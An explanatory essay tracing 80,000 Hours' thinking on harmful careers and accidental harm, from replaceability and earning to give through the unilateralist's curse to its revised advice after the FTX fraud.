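# 80,000 Hours on harmful careers and on doing harm by accident

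## From defending finance jobs to a test for harmful jobs, 2012 to 2017

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. The name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. A group of about forty people, many of them at Oxford, was already using the name in 2011, and the organisation dates its founding to 2012. The group came together around the claim that a graduate who wants to help others may do more good in a bank than in a charity.

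They came to call this earning to give, taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The idea relies on measuring what a person achieves by their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The victim would have recovered fully with the paramedics' help, so the bystander made things worse despite saving a life. Replaceability, which applies the same comparison to jobs, is the degree to which someone else would have done much the same work if you had not taken the job.

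Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes of an act, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of giving away $1 million has an expected value of $100,000. Consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong.

80,000 Hours' early answer to the worry that banking does harm was replaceability. Plenty of people want the jobs, so if an altruist turns one down, somebody else takes it and most of the harm happens anyway, whereas the altruist's donations depend on the altruist taking the job. An early post, *The replaceability effect*, put the giving of the top fifth of spenders at about 0.4% of what they spend, while its imagined banker would give away half of their income. The post conceded that replaceability doesn't remove all of the harm, and that the banker had better do something pretty good with the money.

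### Hit men, oil engineers and wheat traders

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the group and was then writing as Will Crouch, made the public case for bankers in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011). He argued that a banker who earns more than £6 million over a career and gives away half can pay for several charity workers and choose which charities to fund. The first reader to comment observed that the same reasoning applies to hit men, who earn well, would be replaced if they turned down a contract, and can give their fees to the best causes.

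MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, which most non-consequentialists accept in some form. It permits a person to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good. A hit man gets paid only if his victims die, whereas a banker's pay doesn't require anyone to suffer, and an altruistic banker would take the same money without the harm if he could.

The journal version, MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), starts with Sophie, a graduate who can work for a charity at $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two thirds. Her gifts could pay for two charity workers. MacAskill guesses that she could pick charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her charity job would have happened without her. Multiplying these factors (2 × 10 × 2) means she does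 40 times as much good by earning and donating. The result depends most on his guess of ten, though he does cite figures on health programmes in poor countries, where the best achieve 60 times as much as the median.

So far, Sophie's lucrative job has been a harmless one, such as engineering or pharmacy. MacAskill goes further and argues that it is often better to give from a "morally controversial" career than from an innocuous one that pays less. A career is controversial in his sense if there is typically a strong non-consequentialist reason against the work, and he has in mind oil, arms and some kinds of finance. He calls hit men and child traffickers reprehensible and does not defend them.

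His boldest example is Sophie, an engineer considering a job at a petrochemical company. If she refuses it, her replacement will probably help to emit at least as much carbon dioxide. So nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations reach are better off. He argues that the world's poorest people would all tell her to take it. A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case, because different traders make different trades and so hurt different people. To defend the trader, he appeals to the doctrine of double effect. He compares the trader to a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. For either act to be justified, the benefit has to be much larger than the harm. He also gives a real example, Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them inefficient, and used the proceeds to save 1,200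 Jews. Anyone who objects to harmful work because of its victims has to explain why Schindler was right to do this.

But the oil argument holds only if the replacement is nearly perfect. If Sophie's arrival adds even a little to the industry's output, some people are worse off because of her, and it no longer follows that all of them would want her to take the job.

In 2013 80,000 Hours also calculated how harmful a finance job would have to be to outweigh the good done by donating from its salary. An average employee of the investment bank Goldman Sachs earned about $500,000. By the estimates of the time, giving half of that to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, would save about 100 lives a year. For the job to do more harm than good, the employee would have to cause about 100 deaths a year. Across the bank's 32,000 employees, that would be 3.2 million deaths a year,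 around 5% of all deaths in the world. The calculation assigns every employee a full share of the bank's harm, so it does not rely on replaceability.

This is a very strong reply to people who think that a banker giving on this scale does net harm on average. It does not address the worst jobs in the bank. It also doesn't settle the moral question, since killing one person to save five has a positive net effect too. In 2015, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* raised a different objection, that the lives a donation saves are easy to count, while the harm done at work is diffuse, shared with many colleagues and easy to leave out. That is true, but it offered no competing estimate, and the omitted harm would have to be enormous to outweigh the lives saved.

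### The retreat on replaceability

The economic argument about replacement turned out to be weaker. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, pointed out that some firms do not fill a fixed number of posts. Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people earning to give, hired every good enough candidate it could find, so one more recruit meant one more trader. For other firms, Kuhn used the textbook model of supply and demand. In that model, one extra applicant adds e_d / (e_s + e_d) jobs, where e_d and e_s measure how strongly employers' demand and workers' supply respond to pay. The same fraction divides the gains between workers and firms. If demand and supply respond equally, the extra applicant adds half a job. The applicant adds none only if employers would hire the same number of people at any wage.

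Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied under the post that the figure is between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, and that the organisation had never claimed that a person's direct impact in a harmful career is zero. It had, however, come very close to claiming this about good work. *Just what is making a difference*, an 80,000 Hours post now marked as out of date, states that most people in a conventional ethical career make a difference of "almost zero".

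80,000 Hours took this back in July 2015 in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, partly to defend potentially harmful jobs, and apologised. Sometimes an employer can't find a replacement at the same salary. Sometimes the best candidate is much better than the next, and the person who misses out does other work that has its own effects. A very harmful job would still do a lot of harm even if your true impact were half of what it appears to be. Most non-consequentialists would also say that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is just about to shoot them.

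The retreat weakened the case for earning to give less than one might expect. By Todd's figures, replacement reduces a harm to between a fifth and four fifths of its size, while the case for donating rests on much larger factors. But altruists could no longer justify a harmful job just by saying that the harm would have happened anyway. If their choice probably leaves someone worse off, they have to explain why that is permissible.

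### Five reasons to refuse

Todd and MacAskill took up that problem in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2017. The version now online is 80,000 Hours' March 2023 update. By default, Todd and MacAskill advise against taking a job that directly causes serious harm, even if its overall effect looks positive.

They had to consider how much harm a particular job does, and in what way, because every career would break a rule of "do no harm". A doctor will eventually make a fatal mistake, perhaps out of tiredness. A vegan eats grain, and the harvest kills field mice. A hermit in the woods harms almost nobody but also helps nobody. Condemning a whole industry doesn't make sense either, when American finance employs 6 million people, from compliance lawyers to traders. Bankers can also do different kinds of harm, since overpaying one wastes money but fraud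 by one wrongs somebody.

Their first reason for refusing such jobs is that the work may violate people's rights. Almost nobody thinks it right to kill one person and use the organs to save five. Few jobs involve anything that serious, but some involve deceit or breaking other basic moral rules. They add that most ethicists would allow a violation if the stakes were high enough, such as sacrificing one life to save 100,000.

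A first estimate also leaves out some harms. A job that people despise hurts the reputation of whoever takes it, and of any movement they belong to, even if the job is harmless. Working among unethical people weakens a person's character. Motivation also suffers. The industry may shrink, as investment bankers found when new rules after the financial crisis cut their earnings. Other people may also feel freer to take such jobs, and they probably won't donate. 80,000 Hours had dismissed this last effect in its early post on replaceability, arguing that hardly anyone is influenced by a friend's choice of job.

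The estimate of the benefit is probably too high as well. Someone who scores many options and picks the highest tends to pick one they have overestimated, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Wishful thinking raises the estimate further, especially when the job also brings the altruist money or status.

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct, and allowing for that when choosing. Todd and MacAskill cite a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 25.9% deontology (the view that some duties hold whatever the outcome) and 18.2% virtue ethics. With opinion so divided, it seems foolish to be certain of any one theory, and taking a job that several theories condemn is risky. Such a job is also a practical problem, because people who think your work is immoral will not want to cooperate with you.

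Last, a similar but better job is often available. Someone tempted by a harmful part of finance could try venture capital, which also pays very well and seems neutral or positive.

A strict consequentialist who is certain of the theory can ignore the arguments from rights and moral uncertainty, but the other arguments still apply. A ruined reputation and lost allies are consequences, an inflated estimate is a mistake under any theory, and a harmless job that pays nearly as well may be better once hidden harms are counted. These corrections make the harmful job less likely to come out ahead, but a consequentialist who has made them honestly and still finds a large net benefit has no reason left to refuse the job.

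### The threshold and the finance case

For the cases that remain, Todd and MacAskill give a step-by-step test. A person adds up the benefits and the harms, including hidden ones, and stops if the harms are larger. If the benefits are 100 times larger, counting only those that would not have happened otherwise, and the person is highly confident in the figures, the benefits plausibly outweigh the other moral objections. This ratio is the outweighing threshold, which is how many times larger than the harm a benefit must be before it can justify breaking a moral rule. The figure of 100 is only their rough impression of the philosophical literature. They suggest that 10 might be enough for people with more consequentialist views, and that people with stricter views might want over 1,000. For example, lying to an axe murderer about where your family is would meet any of these thresholds.

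For ratios between 1 and 100, whether a job is acceptable depends on how the harm comes about. A job is usually ruled out if it harms people as a means to your end, if they don't consent, if one group is exploited, or if the arrangement is unjust. Terrorists kill civilians as a means, whereas an army fighting a just war may kill some as a side effect while trying not to. A friend who loses to you at poker has accepted the risk, unless you cheat. A sweatshop may pay its workers better than their alternatives and still exploit them. If the harm is only a side effect, the required ratio is much lower, perhaps 2 to 5. Schindler appears again here as an example of an emergency, though 80,000 Hours' current career guide, *Which careers help the most people?*, reminds readers that they are probably not Oskar Schindler.

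The worked example is a finance worker who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. One unit of value is the good done by giving $1 to a random American. A dollar to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people about 100 times poorer, counts as 20 units, a deliberately cautious figure. A dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation does about four times as much good, so it counts as 80. The donations therefore do as much good each year as giving $4 million to random Americans (50,000 × 80), and save about seven lives. There are two rough estimates of the yearly harm: $42,000 for a job that raises the chance of a financial crisis, and about $70,000 for a finance worker's cost to the American economy. These inputs date from 2013 to 2016.

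| Value of the yearly donations | Ratio if the harm is $42,000 | Ratio if the harm is $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million, as estimated | 95 | 57 |
| $400,000, if the estimate is ten times too high | 9.5 | 5.7 |

Taken at face value, the estimate means the job passes for someone who accepts a ratio of 10 to 1 and fails for someone who wants 100 to 1. If the estimate is ten times too high, the job fails for both. Worryingly large errors are plausible here. In the 2013 Goldman Sachs calculation, $250,000 saved 100 lives, or $2,500 a life. In this one, $50,000 saves seven, or about $7,000 a life. The organisation's estimate of what a donated dollar achieves had fallen by almost two thirds within a few years.

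The estimate of harm may also be too low. The $70,000 is a loss to the American economy. Losses to the very poor, as in MacAskill's own example of wheat speculation, should be multiplied by 20, as gifts to them are, and $70,000 of such losses would bring the ratio down to about 3.

When the ratio is below 100, the verdict depends on the job. Before the financial crisis, some people sold mortgages to borrowers who probably could not afford them if interest rates rose a little. They kept quiet about the risk and sometimes relied on fraudulent income statements. They made the sales by deceit, so the work fails on means and consent whether the ratio is 95 to 1 or 6 to 1. A hedge fund trader who profits at the expense of other investors also makes people worse off. Todd and MacAskill compare this with the poker game because, they say, most of the wealth in financial markets belongs to the richest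 1%, who know the risks. If they are right, even a ratio of 5.7 is enough. The comparison is weaker for ordinary savers with money in the same markets, a point Todd and MacAskill do not address.

Even a permissible finance job may not be the best choice, and they think many people with the skills for it would do more good working directly for a useful organisation. The definition of earning to give has since narrowed. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* limits the term to jobs that the donor believes are morally neutral or positive, and donations are typically 20 to 50% of salary.

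Todd and MacAskill also guess at jobs whose harms are probably too great for donations to make up:

- marketing and product research for smoking, alcohol, gambling and payday loans
- factory farming and forest clearing
- fraudulent medicine
- patent trolling, and lobbying for industries that live off favourable rules
- weapons development
- activities that make financial firms highly risky
- tax minimisation for the rich
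- fundraising for a charity that is less effective than average

The fundraiser is on the list because of counterfactual impact. If total giving is roughly fixed, money raised for a weak charity would mostly have gone to a better one. They write that oil and gas "might also qualify", though they have not looked into them much. Four years earlier, MacAskill had used the petrochemical engineer as his leading example of a controversial job worth taking. They warn that none of this is based on thorough research, and they leave some room for careers in national security. The update added a list of forbidden acts, written with the fraud charges against the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in mind.

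A threshold of 100 to 1 fits poorly with all the advice to distrust such calculations. The people most likely to arrive at a ratio above 100 are those who have overestimated the benefit, and they then never consider the questions about means and consent. Todd and MacAskill reply that the ratios assume certainty about the size of the harms and benefits, that real uncertainty calls for much more caution, and that in practice people do better to follow simple rules and avoid whatever ordinary morality condemns as seriously wrong.

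That is sensible, but they do not say how much more caution is needed, and overconfident people also have high confidence. If the simple rules always take precedence, the threshold matters only in emergencies like Schindler's; otherwise, a large enough estimate overrides the rules.

*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* proposes a rule that requires no arithmetic. People should avoid work that is illegal, or that would be illegal if the public knew what it really involved, with allowances for badly drawn laws and civil disobedience. This rules out the mortgage fraudster's work but not the cigarette marketer's, since the public knows well enough what that job involves and has left it legal.

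## How well-meant work makes things worse: the 2018 article

People can also do harm in jobs that nobody objects to. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel (2018), in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, apply this to 80,000 Hours' own advice to work on important problems that few other people are working on. In their original opening, reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018), they argue that setting back work on a very important problem is very bad. If hardly anyone works on the problem, the first few people shape its reputation, affect whether others join, and make early choices that are hard to undo. The version now online adds that a mistake matters more when the person making it has more power.

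Someone who runs a campaign badly can leave the cause worse off than if they had done nothing, whereas a writer whose novel nobody publishes has only wasted some time.

80,000 Hours has revised the article since 2018. The current text mentions Covid-19 and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so those passages must have been added later. The original version already included the idea of fragile fields and listed six ways to do harm.

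### Fragile fields

A fragile field is a young or contested area of work that one person's mistake can set back. 80,000 Hours expects accidental harm to be most common in fields with these features:

- no established reputation or direction
- poor feedback, so that people can't tell whether they are succeeding
- no expert consensus, so that outsiders judge the problem by the people working on it
- opponents who could use one mistake to discredit everybody
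- sensitive information that could do harm if it spread
- unexpectedly good progress so far, which a random shock is more likely to spoil than improve

Global health has few of these features. The field is enormous, almost everyone accepts that it is worthwhile, and people can often measure whether a programme works. A badly run bed net charity can still do harm, but it would hardly discredit bed nets. Work to reduce the risk of human extinction is more delicate. 80,000 Hours thinks policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate.

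### Six routes to harm

Poor judgement is the most obvious way that well-meant work makes things worse. A newcomer who learns that some technology could become a weapon may publicise the danger so that governments prepare for it, but also alert people who would use it. Quarrels can do damage too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who found in 1847 that infections plummeted when doctors washed their hands. He communicated badly and fell out with his hospital, which demoted him and dropped the practice. Thousands of patients died over the following decades. The example is awkward for an article that recommends listening to colleagues, because Semmelweis was right about handwashing.

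Mistakes also damage the reputation of other people in the field. Suppose someone hasn't thought through the objections to a new idea but pitches it to every millionaire who might be interested. The donors say no, and they are less willing to meet the next person with a similar plan. 80,000 Hours later added FTX as a much larger example. Even mediocre work can hurt a small field, because people judge a field by its typical output, and any one paper may be a promising student's introduction to it.

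A project can do good and still be a net loss if it diverts money or staff from something better, as when a fundraiser for a weak charity draws donations away from a better one. 80,000 Hours suggests comparing a project with what its resources would otherwise have achieved. In international development, that could mean asking what GiveDirectly would have done with the same donations. The danger is greatest when a very good salesperson wins over donors who would otherwise have chosen well.

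80,000 Hours uses itself as an example of how early choices lock in. Its early promotion of earning to give brought easy publicity, although it wasn't confident that this was the best option. It has since announced several times that most people should not earn to give. Many people still believe earning to give is its top recommendation, because most readers never revise a first impression and journalists draw on what earlier journalists wrote.

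Crowding out happens when announcing a project discourages others from starting similar ones. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible. When it said that it would research careers, it delayed similar projects within the movement. Crowding out is worst when the announced project leads to nothing. For example, several people told 80,000 Hours that they had not started a local effective altruism group because one already existed, and the existing group then became inactive.

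Finally, each newcomer is one more person for everyone else to coordinate with. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling a group roughly quadruples the number of relationships in it. Trust is also harder to maintain among people who barely know each other.

All six mechanisms are plausible, but the article supports them mostly with invented cases and 80,000 Hours' own history, and doesn't estimate how often any of them occurs. Several also imply that holding back can do harm. For example, if the first people in a field set its direction, a careful person who stays out may leave that job to someone less careful.

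### The unilateralist's curse

Poor judgement is especially dangerous when one person can act without anyone else's agreement. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Soon the details are widely known.

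The unilateralist's curse is that when each member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the value of an action decides whether it happens. This can occur even if nobody is selfish and the group's average estimate is correct. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

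If each of N people has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten people who each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that all ten avoid the mistake is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the harmful project happens about 65% of the time. If six of the ten must agree before anyone acts, the chance that it happens falls to about 0.015%.

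People who can't consult each other can protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise attributes the curse to people ignoring their own fallibility, rather than to groups as such.

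These chances change if the errors are correlated. If all ten people have read the same misleading report, and so are either all correct or all mistaken, the chance that somebody acts drops from 65% to 10%, because the group now judges as one person would. But the chance that six of them agree to a harmful project rises from 0.015% to 10%, so the vote gives no protection. Real groups fall in between. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept that people's information is unlikely to be independent in practice, though they cite work showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation. In a small field where everyone knows everyone, ten endorsements may be worth only two or three independent ones.

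### How many objectors are enough?

80,000 Hours advises people with a risky project to show it to informed people in the field and try to agree with them on its value. If a significant minority still think the project will do significant harm, 80,000 Hours recommends dropping it. That minority doesn't include people who merely think the project is useless.

This is stricter than the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues consider. They also point out the reverse of the curse, in which any member can block a project and so the most pessimistic one decides. In the table below, the same ten people each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a project in either direction. Three out of ten count as a significant minority, and anyone who thinks a project is bad is assumed to think it seriously harmful.

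| Rule | Chance of a harmful project going ahead | Chance of a good project being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 65% | almost zero |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Three objectors can stop it | almost zero | 7% |

With judgement this good, the stricter rule prevents almost no extra harm and blocks more good projects. If each person is wrong 40% of the time, which is plausible in a field with poor feedback, a majority vote lets through 17% of harmful projects and the three-objector rule only 1%. But the three-objector rule also blocks 83% of good projects, compared with 37% under the majority vote. Blocking that many good projects makes sense only when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit or cannot be undone.

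Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also uses this concession against deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past ages were probably too deferential for other reasons, so some unilateralism helped. They also suggest counting the votes of outsiders, who might have backed Ellsberg. Counting outsiders weakens the rule, because someone who can choose the voters can usually find a majority.

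### Deference, training and reversible steps

A person can defer to others without agreeing with them. In an 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (2018), Schubert, a researcher at Oxford, distinguished a person's impression from their all-things-considered view. The impression is what their own evidence suggests, while the all-things-considered view also takes account of what other people think. Someone can tell colleagues that a project looks promising to them and still decline to start it because most of them disagree. If people reported only their views after deferring, they would repeat each other, and their errors would become correlated.

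80,000 Hours now recommends acting on the all-things-considered view when the stakes are high. It says people should rely more on their own impressions when they have a track record or know something others don't, and can try out eccentric ideas in private discussions and small tests.

The article's simplest safeguard is to discard any option that might do great harm and choose the best of the rest. If someone estimates a project's benefits at 110 and its harms at 100, overrating the benefits by a tenth wipes out the gain. 80,000 Hours admits that the options with the greatest benefits often carry the greatest risks, in which case people have to rely on the other safeguards.

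One of these is to train first, generally by working in the area for one to three years before leading anything risky. Giving Compass, a website for donors, excerpted an older version, which warned that complicated areas could take "five years or more". The current text says "longer", and allows for emergencies such as Covid-19, when some useful people had no time to train.

The article also advises people to match projects to their abilities. Someone who wants to change government policy needs much more vetting than a student who runs a few events. People who already have the skills and contacts should probably take on the dangerous projects that others should avoid.

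The last safeguard is to avoid steps that are hard to reverse. An organisation that grows too fast can shrink only by firing people, and a media campaign gives a large audience a first impression that may last.

### Why a consequentialist should keep ordinary rules

80,000 Hours also tells readers to be honest, helpful and polite, to compromise, and to stop cooperating with people who break these norms. In the Wiblin and Harris episode, Schubert argued that the many consequentialists among effective altruists will break norms too often, because the benefits are easy to see and the harms are hidden. For example, a charity can measure the extra donations it gets by exaggerating its results, but not the resulting loss of trust.

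He thinks the costs are larger for members of a community, since one person's dishonesty affects how outsiders see everybody. Wiblin argued that if a lie slightly reduces trust in every member, it does ten times as much damage in a group of 100 as in a group of ten, while the extra donations stay the same. If the lie brings in $20,000 and does each member $500 of damage, the total damage is $5,000 in the group of ten and $50,000 in the group of 100, so the donations exceed the damage only in the smaller group.

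Schubert agreed only "broadly", and the harm may well grow more slowly than this. A donor who catches one liar in a group of 100 learns less about the rest of the group than a donor who catches one in a group of ten.

In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt conclude that communities of do-gooders may need to be much more considerate than common-sense morality requires. They use "considerate" to mean reliable as well as friendly, and Schubert said in the podcast that the point was to follow norms, not to be nice. If someone's project is not working, it is usually more important to be honest than tactful. A very productive researcher also does not have to write a reference for everyone who asks. One reader worried about people who use demands for niceness as a weapon, for example by fiercely attacking others over small lapses.

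Paul Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, offers a more exact rule. He chooses the act whose consequences he likes best, but pretends that choosing it would show everyone he is the kind of person who makes that choice. If he is tempted to reveal a friend's secret, he also weighs what he would have lost if the friend had never told him. He justifies the pretence by pointing out that people form expectations of each other through past dealings, reputation, reading character and reasoning about what someone would do. He thinks almost all of these give him a reason to behave with integrity.

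Christiano argues that secrecy doesn't remove the reason to be honest, because people judge hidden cheating more harshly when they discover it. If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 5% but the loss of trust on discovery is ten times larger, the expected loss is the same. Harsher judgment can't always offset a lower chance of discovery, because someone whose reputation is already ruined has little more to lose. Christiano also admits that some of his reasons for honesty depend on an unusual decision theory. He doesn't treat honesty as absolute, and would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret.

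*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* adds that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation. Integrity valued only for its consequences may therefore not earn the trust that was supposed to justify it.

### The cost of caution

In the opening that 80,000 Hours reprinted in 2018, Wiblin and Lempel predict that cautious readers, who need their advice least, will be the most likely to take it to heart. To limit this effect, the current article repeats that many fields aren't fragile, that it is also bad when qualified people see a gap and wait for someone better, and that few people work on the most pressing problems at all.

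Under the model of the curse, the worry seems serious. Suppose five of the ten people are careful and mistake a harmful project for a good one only 2% of the time, while the other five are bold and do so 18% of the time. The average is still 10%, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 66%. If the warning drives out the five careful people and the bold ones ignore it, the chance falls only to 63%. The field also loses its five best judges, who were the most likely to object if a bold colleague had consulted them first.

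## The collapse of FTX and the rewritten advice, 2022 and 2023

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that holds customers' deposits while they trade digital currencies. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019, and it became the second largest in the world. He secretly moved FTX customers' money into Alameda, a trading firm he had founded earlier. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

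A jury found in 2023 that Sam Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers and investors of billions of dollars, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison (Investment Executive, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*). A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion on 12 June 2026 (American Bankruptcy Institute, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026). His lawyers had wanted to show the jury that FTX had enough funds to cover withdrawals. The court replied that the fraud was complete once the money went to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*). He has applied to President Trump for a pardon. In September 2026 he also asked the Supreme Court for a new trial (Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals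 His Conviction*, 2026).

### What he said about risk

80,000 Hours had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give. After studying physics at MIT, he joined Jane Street, intending to donate what he earned, and then left to start Alameda. By 2022 he was the largest single source of money committed to effective altruism and longtermist projects, which aim to improve the far future. 80,000 Hours presented him as a model, and in February 2022 Rob Wiblin interviewed him on its podcast (80,000 Hours, 2022).

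Bankman-Fried argued that doing good has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good". Money might have diminishing returns, but he guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. He concluded that an altruist should be aggressive and try to "hit home runs".

He had reasoned this way when he started FTX. He thought he had an 80% chance of building a better exchange, but he had no idea how to attract customers. He put the chance of any success at 20%, and nobody else at the company was as optimistic. The largest exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so a 20% chance of joining them was worth perhaps $400 million a year, or $100 million after discounting for optimism, which was enough to justify a venture that would probably fail.

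Wiblin suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a selfish person but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed.

But this is a bad bet if returns diminish at all, because the expected sum is $10 billion either way and the second $10 billion does less good than the first. Returns start to fall long before a donor runs out of good uses for money. Someone who kept taking the bet would also almost certainly end with nothing, since the chance of winning ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

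In his written introduction to the episode, Wiblin compared a certain $1 billion for charity with a 10% chance of $15 billion, and recommended the gamble because its expected value is $1.5 billion. After the collapse he called this somewhere between an oversimplification and an error. He pointed out that 80,000 Hours' own method of comparing problems implies logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of a field's funding does about the same amount of good. If a field already has $5 billion, another $15 billion doubles its funding twice, so a 10% chance of that is worth 0.2 doublings, compared with 0.26 for a certain $1 billion. If the field already has $20 billion, the gamble is slightly better, at 0.08 doublings compared with 0.07.

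Wiblin said he would lean towards the certain billion for the small fields Bankman-Fried cared about, though he would still gamble $1 million for a 10% chance of $15 million. He also regretted not asking about outcomes worse than zero. When a large donor goes bust, people who built organisations and careers around the promised money are left without it. Other donors may be unable to step in, because donors tend to lose money in the same recessions.

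None of this would have made the fraud acceptable, since Bankman-Fried was gambling with other people's deposits. He told Wiblin the chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion was below 10%.

### The picture of frugality

Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as a billionaire who slept on a beanbag at his office and still lived with roommates. Critics later accused 80,000 Hours of promoting a false image of him as a frugal saint, and suspected that senior people in effective altruism had known it was false. Wiblin replied that he had believed the press reports, that Bankman-Fried hadn't contradicted them, and that nobody had contacted him afterwards to correct them. He apologised for any false impression. He also noted that Bankman-Fried had admitted in the interview to liking "nice apartments".

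Wiblin's reply rebuts the charge of deliberate deception, but it also means that 80,000 Hours published a flattering story without checking it. More seriously, several people had left Alameda in 2018 with a low opinion of Bankman-Fried, and critics said some of 80,000 Hours' own staff were among them. The organisation said at the time that its team was still discussing this. A clear warning in 2018 would not have revealed the later fraud, but it would have been a good reason not to present him as a model.

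### From the first statement to the list of changes

In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), 80,000 Hours condemned any immoral or illegal acts and admitted that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried's apparent success. It began removing passages that presented him as a good example, but kept some mentions of him for transparency. On 30 November it removed its links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, which it had recommended as an employer and a source of grants.

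Wiblin was angrier in his own public comments. He wrote that no plausible ethics lets someone who has lost money trading take other people's money to win it back. He also thought that he and others had been too quick to trust people who hadn't earned it. When he discussed the collapse on the podcast feed, the notes directed listeners to the 2017 article on harmful jobs, the 2018 article on accidental harm and the Schubert interview. On 1 December, Wiblin recorded a new introduction for the Bankman-Fried episode (80,000 Hours, 2022).

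80,000 Hours published a list of its changes in May 2023. It stood by the vast majority of its advice, but its article on earning to give now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example and discussed the risk that wealth corrupts the donor. It was more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, such as trying to become a billionaire, but did not rule it out. It now advised people to limit the possible downsides, for themselves and for the world, before looking for large upsides.

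The organisation also toned down its language about maximising, writing of doing "more good" rather than "the most good" and describing doing good as one important goal among several. It gave more space to character, and to governance and accountability for influential people. It put slightly less emphasis on joining the effective altruism community and began to vet the people in its case studies more carefully. It also removed founding a new project from its top recommended careers, partly because FTX's money was gone and partly because so many new projects already existed.

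In a new essay on moderation, Benjamin Todd explained why 80,000 Hours doesn't encourage people to pursue what they think is impartially good to the exclusion of every other value. The staff did not fully agree on the details, but they generally found it plausible that Bankman-Fried's unusual willingness to embrace "naive maximising" had contributed to the collapse.

### Naive optimising

80,000 Hours added a warning to the article on accidental harm against naive optimising, which means pursuing one goal aggressively with an incomplete picture of what matters. A person's estimate of what is best is uncertain, their whole way of thinking about the situation may be wrong, and philosophers have no agreed theory of how to decide under that kind of uncertainty. Any single goal therefore leaves out some things that matter, and the more aggressively someone pursues it, the more they are likely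 to damage those things.

The things left out are usually hard to measure, like the trust that Schubert's exaggerating charity loses. 80,000 Hours relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the authorities introduced a penalty for British hospital waits of more than four hours because hospitals were taking too long to admit patients. Some hospitals then asked ambulances to drive more slowly, since time on the road didn't count. This shortened the recorded waits but delayed patients in reaching a doctor.

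Earning as much as possible to donate it can go wrong in the same way, because money is easy to count and the donor may neglect reputation, character and other ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours also warns about people who consider only future generations, and about founders who believe in their organisation so strongly that they break the law to save it.

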